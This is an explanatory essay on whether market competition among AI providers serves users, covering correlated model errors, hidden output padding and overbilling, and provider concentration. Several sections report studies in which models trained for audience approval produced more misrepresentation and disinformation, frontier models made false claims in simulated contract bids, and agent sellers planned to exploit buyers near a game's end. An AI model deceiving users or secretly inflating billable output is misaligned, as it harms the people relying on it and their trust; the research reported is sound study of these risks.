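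The finding about personalisation is surprising because people often worry that an AI that knows them well will manipulate them. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that each user can work out which personalised model is best for her. In practice, personalisation makes that harder. When everyone uses the same model, a journalist or an expert can test it on behalf of others, but nobody else sees the answers that a personalised assistant gives to one user.

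### What the theorem asks of users and providers

The doctor has to know how well each model would serve her on average. A hospital might find out by testing the models on past patients whose outcomes it knows. A patient asking about a symptom at home has no such records. If users can't tell a model that discloses everything from one that slants its advice, provider 2 gains nothing by being honest, and the proof fails at its first step.

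Another theorem in the paper covers a less calculating user, who honestly reports her current estimates during the conversation. She picks better actions more often, but doesn't always pick the best one. The theorem assumes that she talks to all the models and that her information partly overlaps with theirs. The conversation may have to be extremely long, however. With two drugs to choose from, the formulas in the proof guarantee that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, with 95% confidence, only after about 120 trillion exchanges. Real conversations may reach that accuracy far sooner, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

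Providers must also keep to the rules they announce. If the doctor signs a contract with provider 2 because its model discloses everything, provider 2 could switch to the slanted model once she has stopped looking at alternatives. Its payoff would rise from 0.88 to 0.96, and she would be back at 0.6. AI providers can change a model's instructions overnight, as xAI did with Grok, and they replace their models every few months, so evaluations soon go out of date. The authors accept that commitment is a less suitable assumption for AI agents that change over time, and they suggest studying games in which nobody can commit.

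In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by acting alone, but providers might act together. With the original biases, disclosure lowers provider 1's payoff by only 0.08, so it would lose by compensating provider 2 for giving up 0.88. If provider 1's bias is 2 instead of 0.6, the market alignment condition still holds, with weights of about 0.23 and 0.77, but disclosure lowers provider 1's payoff by 1.2, from 2.6 to 1.4. Provider 1 could then make a payment of 1 to provider 2 to keep quiet, and both companies would be better off while the doctor stayed at 0.6. Providers may not even need an explicit agreement if they compete repeatedly and each learns that disclosing leads the other to disclose too. The two providers with personalised models would be tempted in this way, since mutual silence gives them twice the payoff that competition does.

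Finally, the original theorem assumes that all the providers know the same things. But a drug company may have unpublished evidence of its drug's side effects, which no rival can reveal. The later paper allows for differences in knowledge, but it guarantees the user only what an aligned AI could achieve with the information that the relevant providers have in common.

### How different the models are

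The condition is easiest to meet when the providers' biases differ, whether because of conflicting commercial interests or accidents in training. The paper gives a separate argument for accidents in training. If every provider tries to serve the user but errs at random, the average across many providers will be close to the user's interests. With two possible actions and two possible states of the world, the paper's formula requires 254 providers for 95% confidence that the error is no larger than 0.1. It also requires the providers' mistakes to be independent, and recent measurements show that they are not.

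*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same test items and found that the panel provided about as much independent information as 2.2 models. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

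Changing provider reduces the overlap in errors only a little. Chen tested a smaller group of 15 models on a mixed set of questions and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a provider's family of models and 0.46 across families. Better models don't solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

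A user who asks a second model for its opinion may get the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal benchmark, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would have needed to know which model to believe.

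Models also resemble each other when there is no right answer. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of the replies, and the models said "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where a comparison was possible. The major companies' models were at least as uniform as the rest. Earlier studies reported similar convergence in longer answers, but critics found that the method used in those studies could count very different answers as similar. Parikh avoids that problem by matching single words exactly, although a shared preference for "oak" is very different from a bias that could harm someone.

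Political bias is closer to the concern about corporate capture. *Clash of Languages* (2026) asked 11 models to write passages for and against positions on 14 social and political topics, in 16 languages. A judge rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven, and all 11 models slanted the same way. A user who disliked one model's slant could not have corrected it by consulting the other ten.

Other evidence suggests that a model's political bias depends partly on its developer's country. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites researchers who found that Chinese models favour centralised government and Western models favour liberal democracy, though it also describes earlier work in which 96.3% of models fell in the same quarter of a political map, the libertarian left. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), most models took positions critical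 of the Chinese government, while the Chinese model DeepSeek supported the government on four questions and the French model Mistral on two. At least on questions about China, then, models show the kind of opposed biases the theorem requires.

All these studies measure models' outputs, whereas the market alignment condition concerns what providers want. Two models could make identical mistakes even if their owners had opposite commercial interests. The similarity between models therefore counts strongly against the argument from random errors, but much less against the argument from conflicting interests, which depends more on how the companies earn their money.

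### Whether competition makes models more diverse

Competition might make models more different from one another. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) studies people who use AI to produce things like advertisements or stories and who earn less when others produce the same thing. Raghavan illustrates this with Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. A player whose opponent is secretly using ChatGPT has a reason to use a different assistant.

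In his mathematical model, stronger competition leads to more diverse output, but still less diverse than would be best for society. He also had language models play the game. Which language model did best depended on how much competition there was, and his results suggested that weaker ones would keep some of the market because their answers were different.

This pressure exists only where originality is valuable. A doctor wants the right drug and gains nothing from an unusual suggestion, so Raghavan's argument gives little reason to expect medical or legal assistants to diverge. There is also little sign so far that competition is making models more varied in general. Parikh found that successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers, while the latest generation of Claude gave less conventional ones.

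A wider choice of models can leave users slightly worse off. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) analyses platforms that choose which developer's model to offer. In its example, one model is best for half of the users and another is best for the other half. Each of two platforms offers a different one of these models, and the average benefit to users is 0.85. When a third model with broad appeal enters, both platforms switch to it, and the average falls to 0.84.

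That seems to conflict with the theorem, in which an extra provider never weakens the guarantee. The results differ because Wei and colleagues' platforms must choose from a fixed list of models, each with its own strengths and weaknesses, while a provider in the theorem that sees an underserved user can always give her exactly the AI she needs. Real providers are somewhere in between, since they can retrain a model or change its instructions but do not yet know how to build a perfectly aligned one.

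## The case that rivalry rewards extraction

Competition gives AI providers a reason to improve whatever wins customers and revenue. Critics argue that this often differs from what benefits people, and that companies can profit from the difference through *extraction*, which means taking value from users instead of creating it for them. Examples include manipulation, lock-in and overcharging. On this view, competition rewards companies that extract value and puts those that refuse at a disadvantage.

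### Why a scrupulous company loses ground

Suppose a provider finds a way to earn 10% more from each customer without the customer noticing. It can spend the extra money on things customers do notice, such as lower prices or a better model. A rival that refuses to do the same has less to spend, so its product soon looks worse even though it treats its customers better. The rival can copy the practice or lose market share, and either way the practice spreads, even if every executive involved dislikes it.

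The scrupulous company could try to win customers by exposing the practice, as defenders of competition expect. In 2006 the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why this may fail. Suppose a hotel room costs $100 a night to provide, and hotels make $20 from overpriced extras that guests don't anticipate. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A hotel without such extras has to charge $100, and most guests see only the higher price. If it pays for a campaign to expose its rivals' tricks, guests who learn from it can book the $80 room and avoid the extras.

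Guests in this example lose nothing on average, because the hidden charges fund the discount, though careless guests subsidise careful ones. But not all extraction is returned to customers through lower prices. For example, a cheap subscription does little to compensate someone who loses their savings on bad advice.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) applies the general argument to AI. Companies, politicians and influencers gain directly from more persuasive AI, while the harm from any deception usually falls on the public unless a court holds someone liable. Moloch was a god to whom people sacrificed children, and the blogger Scott Alexander used the name in a 2014 essay for competition that leads everyone to give up something they value. Critics make similar arguments about flattery, hidden advertising and hurried safety tests.

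### Computing that costs more than it is worth

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple way for providers to oversell. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering, rather than during training. The model can reason at length before it replies, or write several answers and pick the best. Extra computing usually improves the answer, but the provider can decide how much to use, and the customer pays for it, including for reasoning the provider doesn't display.

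In the paper's opening example, two providers compete for a task such as diagnosing patients from medical records. Each can run its model in a low or a high mode. Both charge their costs plus 25%, and each percentage point of accuracy is worth $0.02 to the user. The user's surplus is what the answers are worth to her minus the price.

| | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's surplus | Profit if chosen |
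|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low mode | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 |
| Provider 1, high mode | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| Provider 2, low mode | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 |
| Provider 2, high mode | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

The user does better with provider 1 whichever mode it uses, so provider 1 picks the high mode and quadruples its profit. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth $0.40 to her but cost $0.75 to produce. Her surplus falls by about half, to $0.55, which is still more than the $0.375 provider 2 can offer. The combined benefit to the user and provider 1 falls from $1.15 to $0.80.

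Artola Velasco and colleagues prove a general version of this result for users who always choose the best offer. The leading provider uses as much computing as it can while still beating any rival's best possible offer. In the example, provider 1 would have to return to the low mode if provider 2 could offer a surplus of $0.60, so the problem is that competition is too weak. A monopolist would also choose the high mode, and would have even less reason to stop there if it could use more computing.

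The 25% margin also matters, because charging by the amount of computing causes the waste. If provider 1 could set any price, it would use the low mode, waste no computing, and charge just under $1.025. It would earn almost $0.775, and the user would keep slightly more than the $0.375 that provider 2 offers, but would be worse off than before. How much provider 1 can take depends on how weak its rival is.

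The researchers also simulated markets using the measured accuracy and output length of real open-weight models, with typical market prices and an assumed 25% margin. In one market, nine small models competed to solve school mathematics problems, and each could write up to 64 answers per question and submit the best. In equilibrium, the total benefit was 16% below the maximum. In another market, with three reasoning models, the loss was about 0.6%. The larger market had the larger loss, so adding providers is evidently not enough to remove it, although the two markets also used different kinds of model.

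Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction as a remedy. Providers bid a quality and a price for a task, the best combination wins, and the payment leaves the user with the surplus that the second-best bid offered. The winner keeps any benefit it creates beyond that, so wasting computing would only reduce its own profit. In the simulations, the auction raised users' surplus by 29% in the larger market and 2.8% in the smaller one.

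In the opening example, however, the user would pay $0.90 and keep $0.50, less than the $0.55 she gets in the wasteful market. Provider 1 would earn $0.65. The auction also needs someone to measure the quality of answers, which is easier for mathematics than for advice.

### Longer answers and inaccurate bills

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways a provider that charges per token could secretly pad its answers. On all four open-weight models, each method made answers more than ten times as long on average. Accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points, so a customer who checked the answers might not suspect anything.

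The researchers then audited 15 real services and found behaviour consistent with hidden lengthening in seven. The audit relies on the fact that a model already pushed to write at length responds less when the user asks for more detail. In tests on models whose settings the researchers controlled, the audit wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of normal cases. If that rate holds for commercial services, seven flags would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

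Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed intervention that increases the billable output, even one that a provider intended to improve its answers, so the result doesn't show that seven companies set out to cheat. Cloud platforms or resellers run many services, so a flag may reflect badly on a reseller rather than the model's developer. Chen and colleagues cite earlier audits of commercial resellers that found more blatant problems, including models secretly swapped for others and bills off by as much as 62.8%.

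Customers who pay by the token usually have to trust the provider's count, and the same text can often be divided into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a dishonest provider could use this to overcharge by up to 11.2% without raising suspicion. That figure is for one small model with settings that allow unusually varied text, and it fell to 1.8% or 0.28% under stricter settings. The experiment does not show that any provider has done this.

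Customers can compare their bill with what a rival provider would charge, but this helps less if many providers pad their answers. Hirschman described a similar market, in which all the products share a fault.

### How better models can serve users worse

Competition can also turn a technical improvement into a loss for users, even when nobody is hiding anything. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a small mathematical example.

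Imagine 100 people ask for a guide to Java. Sixty mean the programming language and forty mean the Indonesian island, but the models can't distinguish the two groups, so each provider gives everyone the same answer. People choose a provider whose answer suits them and split evenly when several do. A single provider would recommend a programming guide and fail the forty travellers.

With three providers, two recommend programming guides and get 30 users each, while the third recommends a travel guide and gets all 40 travellers. If the third switched to programming, it would drop from 40 users to about 33. If one of the others switched to travel, it would drop from 30 to 20. No provider gains by switching, and every user can find the right answer.

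Now suppose better models use hints from earlier in the conversation to sort people into two groups of 50. In one group, 30 people want the travel guide and 20 want the programming guide. The providers again divide up the answers, and everyone gets the guide they want.

In the other group, 40 people want the programming guide and 10 want the travel guide. All three providers recommend programming. The people who want travel have no better option, so they choose a provider at random, and each provider gets about 17 users. A provider that switched to travel would get only 10, so none switches.

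| Users who cannot get the right answer | One provider | Three providers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic models | 40 | 0 |
| Better models | 30 | 10 |

Each model has become more accurate, but users as a whole now get more wrong answers. When there are two possible answers, some provider will serve a minority only if the minority's share of its group is larger than one divided by the number of providers. With six providers, the ten travellers would be worth serving and the errors would disappear. With two equally well-known providers, a minority is never large enough, and users do no better than with one.

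This is therefore a weak argument against competition itself, because in both rows of the table users do better with three providers than with one, and better still with six. It is a stronger argument against assuming that improvements in individual models benefit everyone. Providers compete for market share, so once their models can identify a large majority, they may all neglect the same small group.

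Jagadeesan and colleagues found similar reversals when they simulated providers competing to classify 50,000 photographs. All providers built on the same pretrained image network, which the researchers varied. With five or eight providers, users got more correct answers when the providers used AlexNet, an older network, than when they used ResNet50, although a single provider would have been more accurate with ResNet50. With three or four providers, ResNet50 was better for users too.

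The model leaves out prices and assumes that all providers share the same underlying technology. It also assumes that users can discover which provider is right for them. That is plausible when a bad answer is obvious, as when someone looking for a beach gets a programming manual, but much less so when someone asks whether a lump is dangerous and can't easily judge the answer.

The errors of real models already overlap in the way that this result implies is harmful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Competition for the majority may not be the cause, since similar training data could have the same effect.

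### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou tested more directly whether competition encourages dishonesty. They simulated three markets, in which a model wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the model to stay faithful to the source.

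The audience consisted of 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model. The personas came from a collection of character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Many other simulated audiences use ordinary demographic profiles instead. For each product, candidate or article, the personas read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou then trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. With *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred. With *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the personas' comments. They compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new items per market, and used GPT-4o to detect several kinds of bad behaviour.

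Training generally made the models more successful. In head-to-head contests with the original version, where 50% would be a tie, the trained Llama won about 56% of sales. Qwen's share of choices on social media rose to 57.5% with text feedback, but its gains in sales were only 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points.

The next table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

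| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57.1%) | 1.27 (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+5.7%) | 2.60 (+14.0%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12.5%) | 29.87 (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6.2%) | 24.97 (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22.3%) | 7.23 (+26.8%) |
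| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26.2%) | 6.41 (+26.2%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+5.6%) | 1.86 (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+26.5%) | 1.37 (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139.2%) | 4.79 (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−14.7%) | 5.53 (−28.9%) |

The study's best-known figures are relative increases, which can make small changes look large. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. GPT-4o scored the pitches three times, and in two rounds the original and trained models had identical rates. The original model's rate varied between rounds by more than the reported increase. The study's summary also pairs the 14.0% with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

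The 188.6% rise in disinformation is much more solid. Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, about 31 more posts per thousand, and the rates hardly varied between rounds. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. But the test for disinformation checked only for numbers missing from the source, so it would have missed false claims without numbers and could have flagged harmless claims that had them.

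On the same task, Llama's rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback, while its posts became more popular. Llama began with a far higher rate than Qwen and ended with a slightly higher one. Training for popularity evidently doesn't always increase disinformation, and the effect may depend on how the model behaved before training.

The results also varied with the audience. When El and Zou replaced the character sketches with simple profiles of age, sex, education, location and income, training still increased misrepresentation by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But on average it left election disinformation unchanged and reduced unsafe encouragement by 5.7%. The models were on average at least as successful with this audience, so they could evidently win without some of the bad behaviour.

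The word "bargain" suggests that success requires dishonesty, which the experiment doesn't quite establish. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half, yet its sales hardly improved. El and Zou report that success and bad behaviour usually increased together, but they compared only a few versions of each model. Training other copies on randomly chosen messages would help show whether competition caused the change or any further training would have.

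A human check supports the claim about persuasion. Thirty-eight people compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The participants never received the products, so they had no chance to discover a false claim. The check covered only one model and one market, and it does not show whether people preferred the new pitches because they were misleading.

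### From advertisers to AI providers

El and Zou studied businesses and politicians who use AI to compete for an audience, not AI providers competing for users. The difference matters because an assistant's users come back every day and can sometimes check what it told them, while the study's simulated shopper reads two pitches and picks one.

The effect of training for approval carries over to AI providers. They also use people's preferences to train their assistants, and a model trained this way learns whatever raises its score, whether or not anyone intended it. In El and Zou's experiment, the instruction to stay faithful to the source did not prevent the increases. A provider that tells its model to be honest while rewarding it for popularity could run into the same problem.

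Advertisers and political campaigns are also customers of AI providers. If they want text that sells, they may prefer a provider whose model will embellish, and the people who read the text have no say in that choice. Providers do not always comply. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI refused the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

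Larger models are not necessarily more honest when they compete. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, bid for 50 simulated contracts. The bidders had information about their own weaknesses, but the client saw only their proposals. Though not told to deceive, the models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions where each submitted a single proposal. GPT-4o acted as both the client and the auditor that checked the claims against the facts.

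Models that were allowed to deceive made more false claims but didn't reliably win more contracts. In longer contests between Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max, the reported win rate was 80% without permission to deceive and 66% with it. Deception began to help once models could learn from the results. In a version that permitted deception, Qwen reviewed one session, rewrote its strategy and raised its win rate from 12% to 56%, while making more false claims. A human client who could ask for references might have been harder to fool.

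### Reputation, repeat purchases and liability

Defenders of competition reply that these experiments end before buyers can react. A shopper who receives a plastic watch case after reading that it was silicone can return it, leave a bad review and buy elsewhere next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabricated claims, which could reduce the harm seen in the experiments.

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler developed the argument about repeat purchases in 1981. A seller will stay honest if cheating would lose it more in future sales than it would gain now. Suppose an honest sale earns $4 and a dishonest one $6. The seller makes one sale a month, and each month the business has a 10% chance of closing for unrelated reasons. An honest seller can expect ten sales and $40. If customers catch one dishonest sale in ten, and a seller who is caught loses all future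 business, a seller who always cheats can expect about five sales and $32.

If customers catch only one dishonest sale in fifty, a cheat can expect about $51, more than an honest seller. A price war can have the same effect. If competition cuts the price by $3, an honest sale earns $1 and a dishonest one $3. Even if customers still catch one dishonest sale in ten, the honest seller can now expect $10 and the cheat about $16. Strong price competition can therefore weaken the incentive to protect a reputation, because honest sellers have less to lose.

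The payoffs of $4 and $6 come from a simulated marketplace in which GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first let the sellers build up public ratings and nothing else. On average, 45.8 of the 357 sales in each run (about 13%) were deceptive. When the researchers asked about strategy, every seller's answer included a plan to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt. Human sellers sometimes do something similar. Lei and colleagues cite an eBay study in which sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site.

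The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, set at $8 for high-quality goods. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and collect the deposit if it was false, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. Deceptive sales fell to 14.0 out of about 462, or 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' benefits nearly doubled, because buyers were more willing to purchase goods backed by a deposit.

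Deposits reduced deception almost to zero under two other kinds of financial pressure, but helped much less when sellers were told they were in a price war. Deceptive sales then averaged 8.0 per run with deposits and 9.8 without, a negligible difference given how much the runs varied. The platform fixed all prices, so the price war existed only in the messages sellers received. There were also only five runs of each version. The result fits the arithmetic above, but it is weak evidence about how real companies would behave.

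Reputation should restrain AI providers most when they sell to large business customers, who buy repeatedly and can test what they get. It may restrain a provider less if it urgently needs revenue, because, like a seller about to leave the market, it gives less weight to future sales. Reputation can't restrain conduct that nobody detects, such as giving an answer that is correct but twice as long as necessary.

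Rivals with opposing interests can help with detection, as in the example of the doctor and the drug companies. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) adds that decisions that are better for the person being advised can still reduce the total benefit once the advisers' gains and losses are counted. A regulator who cares mainly about users therefore has a more direct reason to favour competition than one who gives the companies' interests equal weight.

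Liability can deter deception even when a customer will never buy again. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and El and Zou think the invented claim about silicone could break that law. But someone has to notice the false claim and consider it worth pursuing. A buyer who overpaid by a few dollars for a watch case is unlikely to sue, and a regulator would have to find the few misleading pitches among many more honest ones. A law against deception also doesn't stop a provider from openly charging for more computing than the task is worth.

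## The case that the rivals are too few and too entangled

A third group thinks the number of chatbots overstates how much rivalry there is. It questions an assumption shared by defenders of competition and critics who fear extraction, that the providers really compete for customers. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model, and they buy their computing from an even smaller group. Some of those suppliers own shares in the companies they supply and also sell their own AI models, so a customer who switches assistants may still be paying the same few firms.

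### What it costs to stay in front

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Running its existing models for customers cost only $2.4 billion. The $9.7 billion covers research as well as training, so it is not the cost of a single model, but a company that wants to keep releasing leading models has to keep spending that much. DeepSeek's reported $5 million for one training run shows how cheaply a company can follow the leaders, not what it costs to lead.

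Few newcomers can raise billions without help from a company that already owns data centres. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control about two-thirds of the world's cloud market. Switching cloud providers is expensive, because the three companies' systems don't work together and providers may charge "egress fees" to customers who move their data out. A developer can avoid this by building its own data centres, but Meta spent about $27 billion on them in 2024, which it could afford because of its social media business.

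Corrigan describes four chokepoints: computing, data, access to models, and distribution. Microsoft, for example, raised the price of access to Bing's search results soon after announcing it would add OpenAI's models to Bing. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search company that relies on those results, was about to release its own AI search product. In distribution, Google made Gemini the default assistant on its Pixel phones. Computing still seems to be the tightest chokepoint. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, call it the most significant bottleneck, even though use of efficient open-source models has grown dramatically.

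### Suppliers that are also shareholders and competitors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Amazon and Google together owned 28% of the company that morning, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic has also promised to buy computing from both companies and from Microsoft. The Microsoft figure below comes from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

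| | Stake in Anthropic | Minimum that Anthropic must spend | Competing product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, worth about $161 billion | $110 billion by April 2036 | Nova |
| Google | 13.4%, worth about $147 billion | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Gemini |
| Microsoft | A smaller investor | $44.9 billion | Copilot |

The same three firms take a fee on each sale of Claude through their marketplaces, and Anthropic's prospectus says these arrangements give them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate." Similarly, a supermarket that sells its own coffee next to a supplier's brand knows the supplier's prices and sales.

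Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026 and could provide another $15 billion under a financing agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Some of its investment is in notes that convert into shares. Full conversion would raise its stake substantially, to 23.6%, but a cap currently prevents that.

OpenAI has many of the same backers. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has agreed to invest billions in OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have therefore all invested or agreed to invest in both of the leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

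Anthropic even buys computing power from SpaceX, which now owns xAI, a direct competitor that makes Grok. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Shishene Jing, a lawyer who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, sees two opposite dangers. SpaceX could use its knowledge of Anthropic's plans, or its control of the computing power, to hold Anthropic back. It could also earn so much from Anthropic that it stops trying hard to beat it.

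The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic in effect tied the money to spending on the investor's cloud. Jing argues that smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave can lose business this way even if their service is just as good, because they don't have billions to invest in their customers.

### How much these ties weaken rivalry

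A shareholding of this size reduces the incentive to compete but doesn't remove it. Suppose Google could take a contract from Anthropic that would bring either company $100 in profit. Google would gain the $100 and lose $13.40 through its stake in Anthropic. Even if it also lost a $10 fee for reselling Claude, it would be $76.60 better off.

The example of the doctor and the two drug companies gives a similar result. In the version where provider 1 has a strong bias, provider 2 gains 0.88 by disclosing the truth, and provider 1 loses 1.2. If provider 2 owned 13.4% of provider 1, it would still be 0.72 better off disclosing. It would have to own more than about 73% to be better off staying silent.

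Amazon and Google also cannot simply tell Anthropic what to do, because their shares carry no votes. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board.

Their power as suppliers is harder to measure. Computing is scarce, and according to the prospectus, the cloud firms may put their own needs first, or those of other developers they have invested in. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Jing has the same concern about Nvidia, which could favour the developers it part-owns when chips run short, though she acknowledges there is no public evidence that it has. Her claim that Nvidia's duty to shareholders would require such favouritism goes too far, because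 American courts give directors wide discretion and a chipmaker has good commercial reasons not to alienate its other customers.

Anthropic has tried to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. It built software that moves work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and it is arranging to lease data centres through other partners, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. These steps should make it harder for a supplier to pressure Anthropic, but only a very large company could afford them.

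### Keeping a challenger out with a worse model

An established company may also be able to discourage newcomers through its choice of model. *Markets for Models* (Dasaratha, Ortner and Zhu, 2025) studies firms that sell predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. In statistics, *bias* is systematic error, such as rating every borrower as slightly too risky, and *variance* is error that comes from chance features of a particular dataset. The paper assumes that sellers and customers both want accurate predictions.

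Customers can buy several firms' predictions and average them. Because each firm has its own data, averaging cancels some of the random error, but it can't cancel a systematic error that all the firms share. A newcomer earns money mainly by reducing the random error, so an established firm can make entry less attractive by choosing a model with less random error and more systematic error.

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. The established firm chooses first, and in both cases the newcomer's best response is the balanced model. A customer with no model has an error of 12, and she loses 1 for each unit of error.

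| Established firm's model | Squared bias | Variance | Error alone | Error when combined with newcomer's model | Most the newcomer can charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| More biased | 4 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 3.55 | 1.65 |

Suppose it costs 1.8 to enter the market. If the established firm picks the balanced model, the newcomer enters, each firm charges 2, and the newcomer makes a profit of 0.2. The customer pays 4 and has an error of 3, for a total cost of 7, compared with 12 if she buys nothing. If the established firm picks the more biased model, the newcomer would lose money by entering, so it stays out. The established firm can then charge 6.8, the full value of reducing the error from 12 to 5.2, and the customer is no better off than if she had bought nothing.

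With no threat of entry, the established firm would have chosen the balanced model and charged 7. It gives up 0.2 to keep its price from dropping from 7 to 2. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that there is always some combination of entry costs and customer alternatives that produces this result, if the firms' biases are in the same direction and the established firm can reduce its variance a little by accepting a little more bias.

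The result depends on the established firm sticking to its choice. AI providers replace their models so often that a newcomer might reasonably expect the established firm to drop its biased model once the newcomer had entered. In another version of the analysis where all the firms choose at once, the best outcome for firms and customers combined is always a possible equilibrium.

The paper also gives a reason not to judge a market by its number of firms, since more firms can enter when each one's product is poor. Suppose every firm has the same type of model and entry costs 1. If the variance is 2, two firms enter. If it is 6, three firms enter because there is more random error to remove, but the customer is worse off by 2.

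### Leaders that keep losing the lead

Several economists think the market is more open than this account suggests. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, has called the market for language models "fiercely competitive". Harvard D3, a research institute on digital business, draws on a 2025 article by Andrea Asoni and colleagues to suggest that generative AI may stay open to challengers longer than social media and search did.

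The most detailed recent defence comes from an industry body, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), which it commissioned from the consultancy RBB Economics, finds the evidence consistent with effective competition and favours vigilance over broad new rules. According to CCIA's summary of the findings (2026), the top place on a well-known coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months, and 28 firms launched more than 90 models in 2025. On one service that gives programmers access to many models, the combined share of the three largest American AI developers fell from about 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026.

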